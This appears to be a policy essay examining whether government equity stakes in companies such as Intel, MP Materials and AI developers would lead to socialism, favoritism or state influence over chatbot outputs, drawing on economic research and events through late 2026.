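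Meyerson suggests Louis XIV of France as a different model for Trump and calls the result "self-magnifying socialism". He also quotes his mentor Michael Harrington, founder of the Democratic Socialists of America, who used to say that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the question was whether he could socialize it. Harrington's distinction is close to Engels's and easier to apply than a judgment about Trump's character.

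The comparison with Louis XIV also has an economic side that Meyerson does not mention. The king's finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, gave chosen manufacturers money and monopolies to strengthen France. The glassmaker Saint-Gobain was founded under this policy in 1665, long before Marx was born.

Republican Senator Rand Paul used a much broader definition of socialism in August 2025, after the Intel deal. If socialism means that the government owns the means of production, he asked, "wouldn't the government owning part of Intel be a step toward socialism?" *Republicans discover socialism isn’t so bad when they do it* (Condon, 2025) reports that the conservative radio host Erick Erickson also saw a shift toward socialism. Paul's definition is common in American politics, and under it Bloomberg's charge applies to both Trump and Sanders. But the definition also covers Bismarck's railways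 and the US Postal Service, and it doesn't take into account who controls the company or who benefits.

Sanders said he supported the Intel deal because taxpayers who had given the company billions deserved "a reasonable return on that investment", which is an argument any investor might make and has nothing to do with Marx.

### Could a small stake lead to socialism?

Bloomberg could answer that Marx would approve of where these stakes might lead. Several free-market writers argue that they could lead to more government control. Grover Norquist, who campaigns for lower taxes, writes in The American Spectator, "Today it's government ownership of shares, tomorrow it's board seats." He thinks an official could get his way by threatening to sell the government's shares and drive down the price. Norbert Michel of the Cato Institute told Reason that once a government starts taking stakes, the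 pressure is "always to do more, not less". Reason also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who warned in 1960 that nationalism can be a "bridge" from conservatism to collectivism. He argued that people who think of an industry as "ours" will soon want the government to direct it in the national interest.

Marx and Engels expected a similar progression. They wrote in the *Manifesto* that their early measures would seem inadequate but would require further attacks on private property. But they were describing a workers' government that wanted to abolish private capital. Trump's government does not, so the pressure to go further would have to come from elsewhere, such as officials trying to recover losses or a later president with different aims.

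The number of federal stakes grew from a handful in August 2025 to 41 by December 2026. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) sees them as bids for control and contrasts them with past bailouts because the government has no plan to sell. The government sold its last shares in General Motors in 2013, four years after rescuing the company. But buying into more companies is different from taking more control of each one, as the voting agreement at Intel shows.

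In Sweden, a plan for majority ownership shrank to small stakes, and voters then elected a government that abolished the funds. Westerberg thinks the fight over the funds contributed to Sweden's sharp turn toward free markets. Norquist himself names Sweden as a country that experimented with socialism and gave it up, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each step leads to the next.

Bloomberg's warning about board seats is more relevant to Trump's plan than to Sanders's bill, which would require them from the start. A voluntary 5% stake in OpenAI would give Washington that kind of control only if it came with new terms or if officials were willing to use the government's other powers over the company.

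## How government shareholding could breed favoritism

Bloomberg names the steps that would turn a market into a "smoke-filled backroom" but doesn't explain why each would lead to the next. The argument has five steps when put in order, and each relies on its own assumption about how officials or managers behave.

| Link | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The government gains when the company does well | The officials who make decisions care what the public's shares are worth |
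| It favors the company in rules, contracts and enforcement | Officials have discretion, and neither courts nor Congress stop them |
| Rivals turn to lobbying | A dollar spent on influence earns more than a dollar spent on products |
| Companies choose politically safe projects | Managers fear officials more than they fear falling behind |
| Failure brings a bailout | Letting the company fail would hurt politicians more than rescuing it |

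Some people who share Bernie Sanders's goals accept much of this argument. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier expect a government with AI shares to remove regulations and suppress competition. They think AI billionaires are open to public stakes because the billionaires expect favorable policies to be worth more than the shares they give up.

Government shareholding alone gives officials little personal reason to favor a company, because dividends go to the Treasury and a regulator earns the same salary whether the shares rise or fall. Officials need some other reason to care how the company performs, such as a president who takes credit for the share price or voters who expect an annual check. The more people rely on the money, the stronger this incentive becomes.

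### Deciding whether to delay a model

Suppose a federal agency must decide whether to delay a large developer's new model for security testing. During the delay, $10 billion of profit would go to a startup that already sells a similar model. The Treasury owns no shares in the startup. Both companies pay the full 21% corporate tax on their profit and distribute the rest to shareholders.

| Treasury's stake in the developer | Treasury's income if the developer earns the profit | Treasury's income if the startup earns it | Cost of the delay to the Treasury |
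|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $0 |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 50% | $6.05 billion | $2.1 billion | $3.95 billion |

Without shares, the Treasury has no financial reason to prefer either company. With a 5% stake, it would lose about as much as the federal government collects in 40 minutes, which is unlikely to sway anyone. Even with a 50% stake, the loss is small compared with the federal budget.

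A fall in the share price could matter more than the lost profit. If investors decided that a $1 trillion developer had lost its lead and its shares fell by a tenth, the Treasury would lose $5 billion on a 5% stake and $50 billion on a 50% stake, and the loss would be public the same day. A government with half the votes might also have directors on the developer's board, who could press the agency for a quick decision or hold the model back themselves.

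Ownership could also make the agency stricter. If criminals used the developer's model to attack hospitals, voters would blame a government that owned half of the company. To avoid that blame, the agency might delay the developer's model and pay less attention to the startup's. Either way, factors other than how dangerous each model was would influence its decisions.

The administration made similar decisions in June 2026 about companies in which it held no shares. It issued an export control order to Anthropic but only made a request of OpenAI, although regulators reportedly considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about as capable as Anthropic's model (NBC Palm Springs, *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*, 2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

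Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. If the Treasury had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, the public would have had another possible explanation for the difference and no easy way to rule it out. A stake can therefore damage trust in a regulator even when its officials act honestly.

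### What politicians want from companies

A well-known economic model from 1994 supports Bloomberg's suspicion of government owners, but for a different reason. In the model of Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms*, a politician bargains with a manager who acts for the private shareholders. The politician wants the company to employ workers it doesn't need, because they will support him in return. He can offer a subsidy from the Treasury, and either side can bribe the other. Their payoffs are:

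- Politician: B(L) − C(T) + b
- Manager: aπ + T − wL − b

L is the number of unneeded workers, w is the wage of each, and B(L) is what their support is worth to the politician. T is the subsidy, adjusted for the Treasury's share of the company's gains and costs. C(T) is how much paying it hurts the politician politically, which is usually less than T because the politician is spending the public's money. π is what the company earns before it hires the extra workers, a is the fraction of the company that private shareholders own, and b is the manager's bribe to the politician.

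The model separates the right to a company's income from control over its decisions. If bribes are impossible, the company hires fewer unneeded workers when the manager controls hiring than when the politician does. When the manager has control, the Treasury's share of the income makes no difference in the basic model, so by that reasoning a nonvoting stake would do little harm. But when Shleifer and Vishny add a limit on subsidies to profitable companies, private ownership matters again, because owners would rather keep their profits than spend them on unneeded staff.

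In this model, a politician who controls hiring can abuse a company more easily when the state owns half of it than when the state owns all of it. Suppose he wants the company to hire 1,000 unneeded workers at $100,000 each. If the state owns the whole company, the Treasury bears the full $100 million and may object. If private investors own half, they bear $50 million of that, so he can press for more.

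Bloomberg's regulator protects the company's profits, whereas this politician sacrifices them for votes. The model also has no competing companies, so we can't use it to judge whether startups would suffer. The model fits Bloomberg's fourth link better. Shleifer and Vishny cite the Concorde, the supersonic airliner that French politicians chose to build instead of a jet with wider appeal.

They also cite several studies that found private companies more efficient than comparable state-owned ones. American agencies that provided city services typically employed 20% to 30% more people than private contractors for the same output. But this research is more than thirty years old and mostly concerns organizations that governments ran themselves. It is a reason to worry about the government managing an AI company, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a 5% holding.

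A later test, *State Ownership and Corruption* (Billon and Gillanders, 2015), is more favorable to state ownership. It found that each additional percentage point of state ownership was associated with about $125 less in bribes a year, as the model suggests. That is only mildly reassuring, since a state-owned company may get favors without paying for them.

### Loans, fines and rescues

The most detailed evidence of political favoritism comes from Pakistan. In *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?* (2005), Khwaja and Mian examined every corporate loan there from 1996 to 2002, covering more than 90,000 companies. They counted a company as connected if one of its directors had run for national or provincial office. Connected companies borrowed 45% more than others, and their default rates were 50% higher.

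Only government banks favored politically connected companies. Khwaja and Mian compared how different banks treated the same company, so differences between connected companies and other borrowers are unlikely to explain the favoritism. The favors grew when the politician or his party won an election and were smaller where more people voted. Politicians could get bank officers promoted or transferred, and the state kept the banks open despite their losses. Khwaja and Mian estimated the cost to the economy at 0.3% to 1.9% of annual output.

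In Pakistan, though, the state owned the lender, and the politicians were helping companies where they were directors and usually owners. The study doesn't test whether a government favors a company because the public owns shares in it. It is more relevant to how the managers of a public fund might behave if politicians controlled their careers. A social mission alone did not create the problem, since government banks with missions such as lending to small businesses had many defaults but showed no political bias.

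Research on pollution rules is more relevant to Bloomberg's argument about regulators. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared how public and private facilities in the United States complied with clean air and drinking water laws. Their data covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break clean air rules and 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations. Public violators were 20% less likely than private violators to pay a fine, according to an article on an LSE blog.

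These facilities belonged entirely to governments, and often a different government enforced the rules. Konisky and Teodoro think public agencies have more reason than companies to fight regulations through politics, and that the usual penalties may work less well on them. A developer with a 5% public stake would still have private shareholders who would lose money when it paid a fine. The findings are therefore a better guide to what might happen if the government controlled the company than if it held a small stake.

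American evidence on lobbying comes from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the federal rescue that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Its largest part bought $205 billion of shares in banks. In *The Politics of Government Investment*, Duchin and Sosyura (2011) studied 537 listed companies that could apply. Having a director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator raised a company's chance of approval by 9.1 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in lobbying, adjusted for company size, raised it by 7.6 points. Lobbying unrelated agencies made little difference, which suggests that influence over this program mattered.

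The investments in connected banks also turned out worse. After the rescue, the quarterly stock returns of the most connected 25% of recipients fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the least connected 25%. This is good evidence that American companies can lobby successfully for public investment. Under OpenAI's reported offer, developers would have no federal cash to compete for, but they could still compete for lenient regulation.

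TARP also suggests that politics can influence companies even when the government's shares carry no vote. The Treasury held non-voting shares in the banks, and Congress had no formal say over their lending. But *Political Borders and Bank Lending in Post-Crisis America* (Chavaz and Rose, 2016) found that recipients increased mortgage and small business lending by 23% to 60% more inside the district of their local member of Congress than outside it. The study compared neighborhoods on either side of district borders, where economic conditions were similar. The effect appeared only if the member had voted for the rescue, and it was stronger if the financial industry had given that member large donations.

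Chavaz and Rose point out that earlier studies mostly covered government-controlled banks in countries with weak institutions. Their result shows that nonvoting shares are not a complete safeguard, even in the United States. But the shares may not have been what put pressure on the banks. Congress could change the terms of the rescue without the banks' consent, and did so in 2009 to restrict executives' pay. Members could also embarrass bankers at public hearings. If an AI company donated a stake on fixed terms, politicians would have fewer ways to threaten the company.

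The last two steps in Bloomberg's argument fit together poorly. He thinks public money makes managers cautious, but a company that expects a rescue has reason to take risks. In other work, Duchin and Sosyura found that banks took significantly more risk after receiving TARP money. The government owned no shares in these banks before it rescued them, so a bailout doesn't require an earlier stake. Duchin and Sosyura also cite a study of 35 countries in which politically connected companies were more likely to get government help when they were in trouble.

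Shares can reduce the cost of a rescue. When Congress backed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, it insisted on warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The government made about $300 million from them, according to Arnab Datta, who works on policy at the think tanks Employ America and the Institute for Progress.

### Minority stakes in Brazil

Brazil's state development bank is a closer comparison for a 5% holding than fully state-owned companies are, because it bought minority stakes in many listed companies. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (Lazzarini and Musacchio, 2011) studied 296 companies between 1995 and 2003 and found that these purchases raised return on assets and investment. It concluded that such stakes can help if governments don't interfere.

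A later paper by Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio, also titled *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder*, confirmed the gain in returns but found that it shrank as Brazil's institutions developed. The paper argues that state investment makes up for problems such as a shortage of private capital. American AI companies can already raise enormous sums from private investors, so they would probably benefit much less.

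Even the Brazilian gains are uncertain. *What Do Development Banks Do?*, by Lazzarini, Musacchio and colleagues, found no consistent effect of the bank's loans and share purchases on companies' performance or investment. It also found that the bank subsidized companies that could have found money elsewhere, rather than systematically lending to weak ones, as Bloomberg's argument might suggest it would. None of these studies measured whether regulators treated the companies more leniently, and a company that received favors might well have reported higher profits.

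### Can safeguards break the chain?

**Arm's-length management** means that professional managers, not politicians, decide when to buy and sell the shares and how to vote them. Datta suggests setting the conditions for a sale before the government invests and making the sale as automatic as possible. After the 2008 crisis, the Treasury hired private firms to handle the sale of shares it had acquired. Such rules could stop a president from threatening to dump a company's stock. But they wouldn't stop a regulator who knew about the stake from wanting its value to rise, so the regulator would also need to be independent. Datta also admits that automatic rules stop working when a company is struggling and officials must choose between investing more and letting it fail.

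Nonvoting shares would keep officials from choosing directors or blocking products. But the government would still have a financial interest in the companies, and the TARP evidence suggests that politicians can find other ways to apply pressure.

**Equal stakes in all competitors** would address that financial interest more directly. If the Treasury in the earlier example also held 5% of the startup, it would receive $2.5 billion whichever company earned the profit, and the delay would cost it nothing. Equal stakes would also address another of Datta's concerns, that companies might seek government investment they don't need just to keep up with a favored rival. The government would have to hold the same percentage of small companies too, or it would still have a reason to protect large developers from newcomers.

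An investor who owns part of every competitor gains little when they compete. Suppose one developer cuts its prices, which raises its profit by $1 billion and lowers its rival's by $1.5 billion. An investor who owns shares only in the first developer gains, but one who owns 5% of both loses $25 million.

Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in competing companies, and they disagree about how much it matters. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated in 2018 that shared investors had raised American airline fares by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone reexamined the data in 2022 and attributed the pattern to airlines' market shares, not their ownership. The danger is probably small if the government holds 5% of each AI developer without votes. It would be more serious at 50% with board seats, because the government could then discourage price cuts at every company.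 The government would also have to enforce competition law against companies it partly owned.

### The case for using the votes

Wilkins and Tucker, of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, think the debate focuses too much on money. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), they argue that public votes and board seats would give citizens a say in decisions that a few executives now make, such as whether to put user engagement ahead of accuracy in a chatbot. Voters can't choose OpenAI's board, and customers can influence it only through what they buy.

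Their main example is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which has used its votes to limit executives' pay and promote the hiring of women. The government has also told the fund to press the more than 7,000 companies in its portfolio to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Sanders and Schneier draw the opposite lesson, arguing that Norway's dependence on oil companies has discouraged its government from acting on climate change. Both accounts could be right, since a fund can press companies to cut emissions while its government protects the oil industry that finances it.

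Norway's example is also less reassuring than it seems, because its fund invests abroad. Other governments write most of the rules for the companies in which the fund holds shares, so the Norwegian government has few chances to favor them. The U.S. government, by contrast, would regulate the same AI companies whose shares it voted.

Wilkins and Tucker acknowledge that public stakes could worsen corruption, and that a president's allies might use the government's shareholder votes to enrich his family. They want Congress to oversee those votes, and they also want court reform and campaign finance reform. They add that AI companies already spend heavily on elections without any public shareholder. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks today's market is free of politics, but it doesn't show that public stakes would improve matters.

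Wilkins and Tucker's proposal also conflicts with the safeguards against favoritism. They want the public to use its voting power, but nonvoting shares limit political interference by removing that power. A government can invest passively or try to steer the industry, but the more it steers, the more companies gain by lobbying it.

Sanders and Schneier would use taxes to share the money from AI and a "public option" to influence the technology. Public institutions would build their own AI models, which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Switzerland has already built one, Apertus. It performs well below the leading commercial models, but much more information about how it works is public. Under this approach, the government would have no reason to raise private AI companies' share prices. But it might still favor its own model, so some conflict between its roles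 as owner and regulator would remain.

### What an owner could make a chatbot say

Bloomberg's warning that AI propaganda "would make George Orwell blush" is separate from the argument about backroom favoritism, because a government could distort a chatbot's answers without favoring the company that makes it.

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave, and use it in training and testing to shape what the models say. McMullan and Frazier (2026) explain in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that politicians may want to change these documents because they are in plain English, so a congressional aide could edit one without technical help, and because a change can affect everything a future model learns.

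An owner with enough votes could elect new directors, who could appoint executives willing to rewrite the document. They might add an instruction to give the government's account of a war first and treat other accounts as doubtful. After retraining, users would see only the model's answers, and many might not notice the change. McMullan and Frazier cite research finding that AI's political answers tend to influence readers.

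A nonvoting 5% stake would give the government none of this power. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, nevertheless says that owning part of an AI lab would give the state "backdoor remote control" over the lab's outputs. It expects officials to use their financial leverage to pressure companies in private. But a small shareholder without a vote has little leverage. Officials could make more serious threats through regulation and contracts, which don't depend on owning shares.

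The federal government has begun to use some of those powers. As Lawfare's podcast describes it, Trump's order on "Woke AI" bars federal agencies from buying models that fail to pursue objective truth. McMullan and Frazier think the government has considerable freedom to choose what it buys, but much less to dictate what companies tell everyone else. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. A law that forced political views into an AI company's document would face similar objections, although courts might accept some rules on national security grounds.

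Voting control could help the government get around those limits. A company can challenge a law in court, but if government directors persuade its board to change the document, there may be no official order to challenge. A company under their control would also have little reason to sue. Courts might decide that such a company was part of the government and had to obey the First Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled this way on the railroad Amtrak in 1995, but Congress had created Amtrak and the government appointed most of its directors. A private AI company in which the government later acquired shares might not meet that test.

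Private owners can slant a chatbot's answers too, and the First Amendment generally protects their right to do so. Users' main defense is switching to a competitor. Equal voting stakes in every leading developer would remove the government's reason to favor one over another, but they would also weaken this defense, because the government would be a shareholder in the leading competitors too.

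## The favoritism charge applied to Trump

Bloomberg's prediction about government shareholding can be tested against recent experience, because the Trump administration has been taking stakes in companies since the summer of 2025. Some of those companies later received valuable help. But the best evidence of political pressure comes from before the government owned the stakes, when officials used their power over grants and mergers to get them.

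When the government helps a company it partly owns, the help may be unfair to competitors without being cronyism. To show cronyism, a critic also needs evidence that the company got the help because of connections or loyalty.

### The first deals and the count since

The administration took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, agreed in July to buy shares in the rare-earth miner MP Materials, and got its Intel stake in August. Rumage's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* listed 11 companies by late January 2026. The government held no ordinary shares in several of them. It had only the golden share in U.S. Steel and might receive shares in Westinghouse and ReElement Technologies later. Nvidia had only agreed to hand over part of its revenue from chip sales to China.

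The New York Times counted more than two dozen companies by mid-July, according to Political Wire's *Trump Takes Equity Stakes in Dozens of Firms* (2026), and CBS News counted 41 on December 1. The totals vary partly because some deals are unfinished. For example, the seven AI suppliers that Stoll described had signed only letters of intent. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that no agency publishes an official list.

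Most of the early deals were in semiconductors, critical minerals and nuclear energy. The Commerce Department later announced nine quantum computing deals in one week. The government also took a 35% stake in a company competing for oil business in Venezuela, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations put the money involved at about $30 billion.

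The administration says it needs these stakes for national security and to compete in fields such as AI. That is enough to explain some of its choices, such as Intel and MP Materials, without assuming a friendship with the president. Intel is the only US-headquartered company that can make advanced chips, and MP Materials runs the country's only rare-earth mine, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

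How the administration chose companies is harder to defend. Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* contrasts these deals with the Biden administration's industrial subsidies, for which companies competed under published rules. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in December 2025 that each stake was decided "case by case", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hassett Likens US Company Stakes to Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2025). Without published criteria, a company that loses out can't tell whether the reason was its product or its lack of connections.

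### How the government got its Intel shares

Trump did not favor Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. On August 7, 2025, he called Tan "highly conflicted" over his business ties to China and demanded his immediate resignation (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump accuses Intel CEO of being ‘highly conflicted,’ demands resignation*).

Tan went to the Oval Office four days later. Trump said afterward that he had asked for 10% of the company at that meeting. According to GBH (2025), a public broadcaster in Boston, Trump said Tan walked in "wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

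The government already owed Intel money under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The Biden administration had promised the company up to $11 billion, but according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*, only about $2.2 billion had arrived by March 2025, when Trump's officials put the rest on hold. The government paid for its stake with $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act money and a separate $3.2 billion award. In return for this $8.9 billion, Intel gave the government 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each.

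Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, relays WIRED's account of the board papers. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel not to treat the offer as a negotiation. He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict, and he asked the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

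Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Both accounts could be true, since a board can win concessions on an offer it feels unable to refuse. According to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a friendlier version, saying Tan had told him earlier that he didn't want the government's handouts.

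The final terms gave the government little direct control. It has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. That gives Intel's other shareholders a reason not to sell the factories. In exchange, Intel no longer had to share profits from the $2.2 billion grant or risk having to repay it.

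In a securities filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump, activist investor in the White House* (2025), Intel warned investors that government ownership could expose it to "foreign subsidy laws" and other restrictions abroad. The company also said it could not guarantee that this administration or a later one would keep to the terms of the deal. Bloomberg leaves out these risks of political ownership, which fall on the part-owned company instead of its competitors.

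### Did the government make $50 billion?

Trump has claimed a $50 billion gain on Intel. The shares cost $8.87 billion, so a gain that size would require them to be worth $58.87 billion, or about $136 a share.

| Date in 2026 | Closing price | Value of the stake | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | $94.75 | $41.1 billion | $32.2 billion |
| May 8 | $124.92 | $54.1 billion | $45.3 billion |
| June 22 | About $141 | $61 billion | $52 billion |
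| November 27 | $57.40 | $24.9 billion | $16.0 billion |

Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, took the June figure from Intel's record close. Trump's claim was therefore correct at the peak, but about two-thirds of that gain had disappeared by late November. The remaining $16 billion is still an excellent return on paper.

Trump reaches a higher number by treating the shares as free. On the day the board approved the deal, he wrote that the country had paid nothing for them. His view has some merit because the government had already promised Intel the money and might have had to pay it anyway. Counted this way, a share price of about $115 would produce a $50 billion gain, and the gain in late November would be almost $25 billion.

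But the government hasn't sold any shares to lock in the gain. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reported in July that about a third of the shares were still in escrow, to be released to the government as Intel meets milestones in a Pentagon chip program.

The rise is also weak evidence of how well the government chooses companies. Rami and Griffin (2026), in *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*, point to better earnings and a boom in chip stocks as AI companies bought more hardware. They also cite an investor who thinks the government's purchase turned Intel around. If he is right, part of the gain reflects an expectation of official support, which is what worries Bloomberg.

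### The lawsuit to undo the deal

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department to unwind the government's stake. He argues that the CHIPS Act doesn't let the government demand shares as a condition of a grant, and that the directors breached their duty to shareholders when they "caved to the government's extortion".

The case reached Delaware's federal court on April 10, 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). On May 21, the directors and the government asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, which Lutnick says is important for the defense industry.

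The judge had not ruled by early December and was due to hear the case on December 10. A motion to dismiss mainly tests whether the claims could succeed if the plaintiff's facts were true, so the hearing is unlikely to settle whether officials coerced Intel. Paisner's case is separate from the suit reported in Claims Journal's *Intel Sued By Shareholders Following 29% Stock Plunge* (2026), in which investors accuse Intel of hiding the effects of a business slowdown.

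The law professor Ann Lipton told Rami and Griffin that a victory for Paisner would call other CHIPS Act investments into question. The Commerce Department has used the same law to invest in IBM and GlobalFoundries. A ruling for Paisner would matter less for OpenAI's reported offer, because OpenAI would be donating shares rather than exchanging them for a grant.

Other deals also face legal doubts. Sandler argues that most, if not all, of the early investments lacked a sound basis in spending law. MP Materials itself warned investors that a court or a later government might find its agreement unauthorized.

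### A veto without profits at U.S. Steel

The golden share in U.S. Steel lets the government veto certain company decisions but gives it no claim on profits. President Biden had blocked the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel on national security grounds. Trump allowed the sale on condition that the government get this veto. U.S. Steel's charter gives the veto to Trump by name while he is president, and afterward to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

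The administration used the golden share in September 2025 to stop U.S. Steel from closing a steel facility in Illinois, according to Rumage. The Treasury had no dividends to protect, but keeping the plant open pleased workers and their neighbors, and U.S. Steel's owner paid for it. The administration acted much like the politician in Shleifer and Vishny's model, who wants a company to employ more people than it needs.

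The decision may still have been good policy. A government could reasonably want to preserve steelmaking capacity for a war, and protecting those jobs was part of the case for having a veto. But it is the clearest example of the administration using a share to overrule a company's business decision. The government's power came entirely from the veto, so limiting it to a small financial stake would prevent this kind of interference, at least through ownership.

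### Help for companies the government partly owns

MP Materials received the most explicit help. The Pentagon bought $400 million of its shares and guaranteed a minimum price for its products for ten years, at nearly double the Chinese market price. Taxpayers cover the difference if the market price falls below the minimum. A new mining company without such a guarantee would have to compete against one that is much less exposed to low prices.

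The Pentagon had a reason for the guarantee beyond its investment. China had restricted rare-earth exports earlier in 2025, forcing some American factories to close temporarily, and Chinese producers could undercut a new American supplier. The guarantee and the shares were also part of the same deal, so the guarantee isn't evidence that officials became more generous after they owned shares.

Trilogy Metals, a Canadian mining company, raises a similar problem. In October 2025 the US government agreed to take a 10% stake in it and approved a 211-mile road to the remote part of Alaska where it has mining claims. Its shares rose from $2.09 to as much as $10.60 within days. But Trump's first administration had already approved the road in 2020, so the investment may have strengthened his support for the road but can't have started it.

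Officials tried to find customers for Intel. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump Personally Brokered the Apple-Intel Deal* (2026) relays a secondhand account from a talk-show host that Lutnick repeatedly urged the heads of Apple, Nvidia and other companies to work with Intel, and that Trump told Apple's Tim Cook, "I like Intel." Trump's own announcement in June that Apple would work with Intel is well documented, and it sent the shares to a record. In a post covered by CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*, he noted that the government's stake was now worth $60 billion.

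A president who promotes a company's products and then boasts about its share price evidently cares what the shares are worth. But there is no documented case of a regulator treating Intel leniently because the government owned part of it. Official enthusiasm didn't protect the stock either, which fell about 60% between June 22 and early November without a government rescue.

The administration has also bought stakes in competing companies, as in the nine quantum computing deals, so it has less reason to favor any one of them.

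### Family, donors and the president's own shares

Several people close to Trump had money in companies that received federal deals.

- **Vulcan Elements**, a maker of rare-earth magnets, received a $620 million Pentagon loan in November 2025. A few months earlier it had raised money from 1789 Capital, an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. His representatives said he had no part in the federal deal.
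- **Trilogy Metals** counted the hedge fund of John Paulson, a major Trump fundraiser, among its largest shareholders when the government invested.
- **USA Rare Earth** used Cantor Fitzgerald, which Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, to help raise private money alongside an investment by his department.

These connections are facts and a good reason to investigate, but their influence on the decisions remains an allegation. Each company also had a plausible strategic purpose, and investors who follow the president's priorities would likely own such companies anyway. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know which other companies the agencies considered and who spoke to whom.

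Trump's own investments create a more direct conflict. Roytburg reported, citing ethics filings, that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, while his administration held its stake and could help the company. No one had alleged insider trading. The White House says his children manage his assets in a trust. That keeps him from placing the orders but, unlike a blind trust, doesn't stop him from knowing what he owns. The criminal law that bars most federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances doesn't apply to the president.

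Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, abruptly left the company in November. Trump says he persuaded the board to bring Huang back (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*). Financial disclosures show that Trump held tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia stock, and CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant* reported that he stood to profit from Huang's return.

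This is a documented conflict of interest, whatever Trump's motive was. He might have wanted Huang back even if he had owned no shares. But the government had no stake in Nvidia, so public ownership did not cause the conflict. Requiring presidents to sell their shares would do more to prevent a repeat than banning federal stakes.

### Who is watching the portfolio

The deals are spread across at least four agencies, and the government keeps no combined public record of them. The Council on Foreign Relations, a private organization, maintains the most complete record. Privately held companies, such as Vulcan Elements, don't have to publish securities filings. Under federal budget rules, the government records what it spends on shares but has little means of recording gains, so the rise in Intel's shares appeared in no budget document.

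During the 2008 bank rescue, by contrast, Congress created a special inspector general, who sent it quarterly reports, and a separate oversight panel. Even then, the inspector complained that taxpayers weren't learning what banks did with the rescue money. A Treasury spokesperson told Roytburg that agencies report their stakes differently because they rely on different laws, but the gaps in reporting remain.

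Hassett's defense is that "the government isn't taking over the management" of these companies, which is broadly right. He also said the government doesn't hold voting shares, which is wrong about Intel. Its Intel shares carry votes, although it has agreed how to cast most of them. At Trilogy, the government also secured the right to appoint an independent director for three years.

Congress is likely to scrutinize the deals more closely in 2027. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has already written to Lutnick to question the Intel deal, is in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee when Democrats take control in January. Subpoenas could produce internal records showing how officials chose companies. Investigators will have political motives, but those records would still be better evidence than a suspicious list of shareholders.

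### Pressure on Anthropic, without a stake

The administration's fight with Anthropic tests whether officials need to own shares in an AI company to pressure it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work.

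Two courts have ruled differently on two versions of the designation, which rest on different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

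Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

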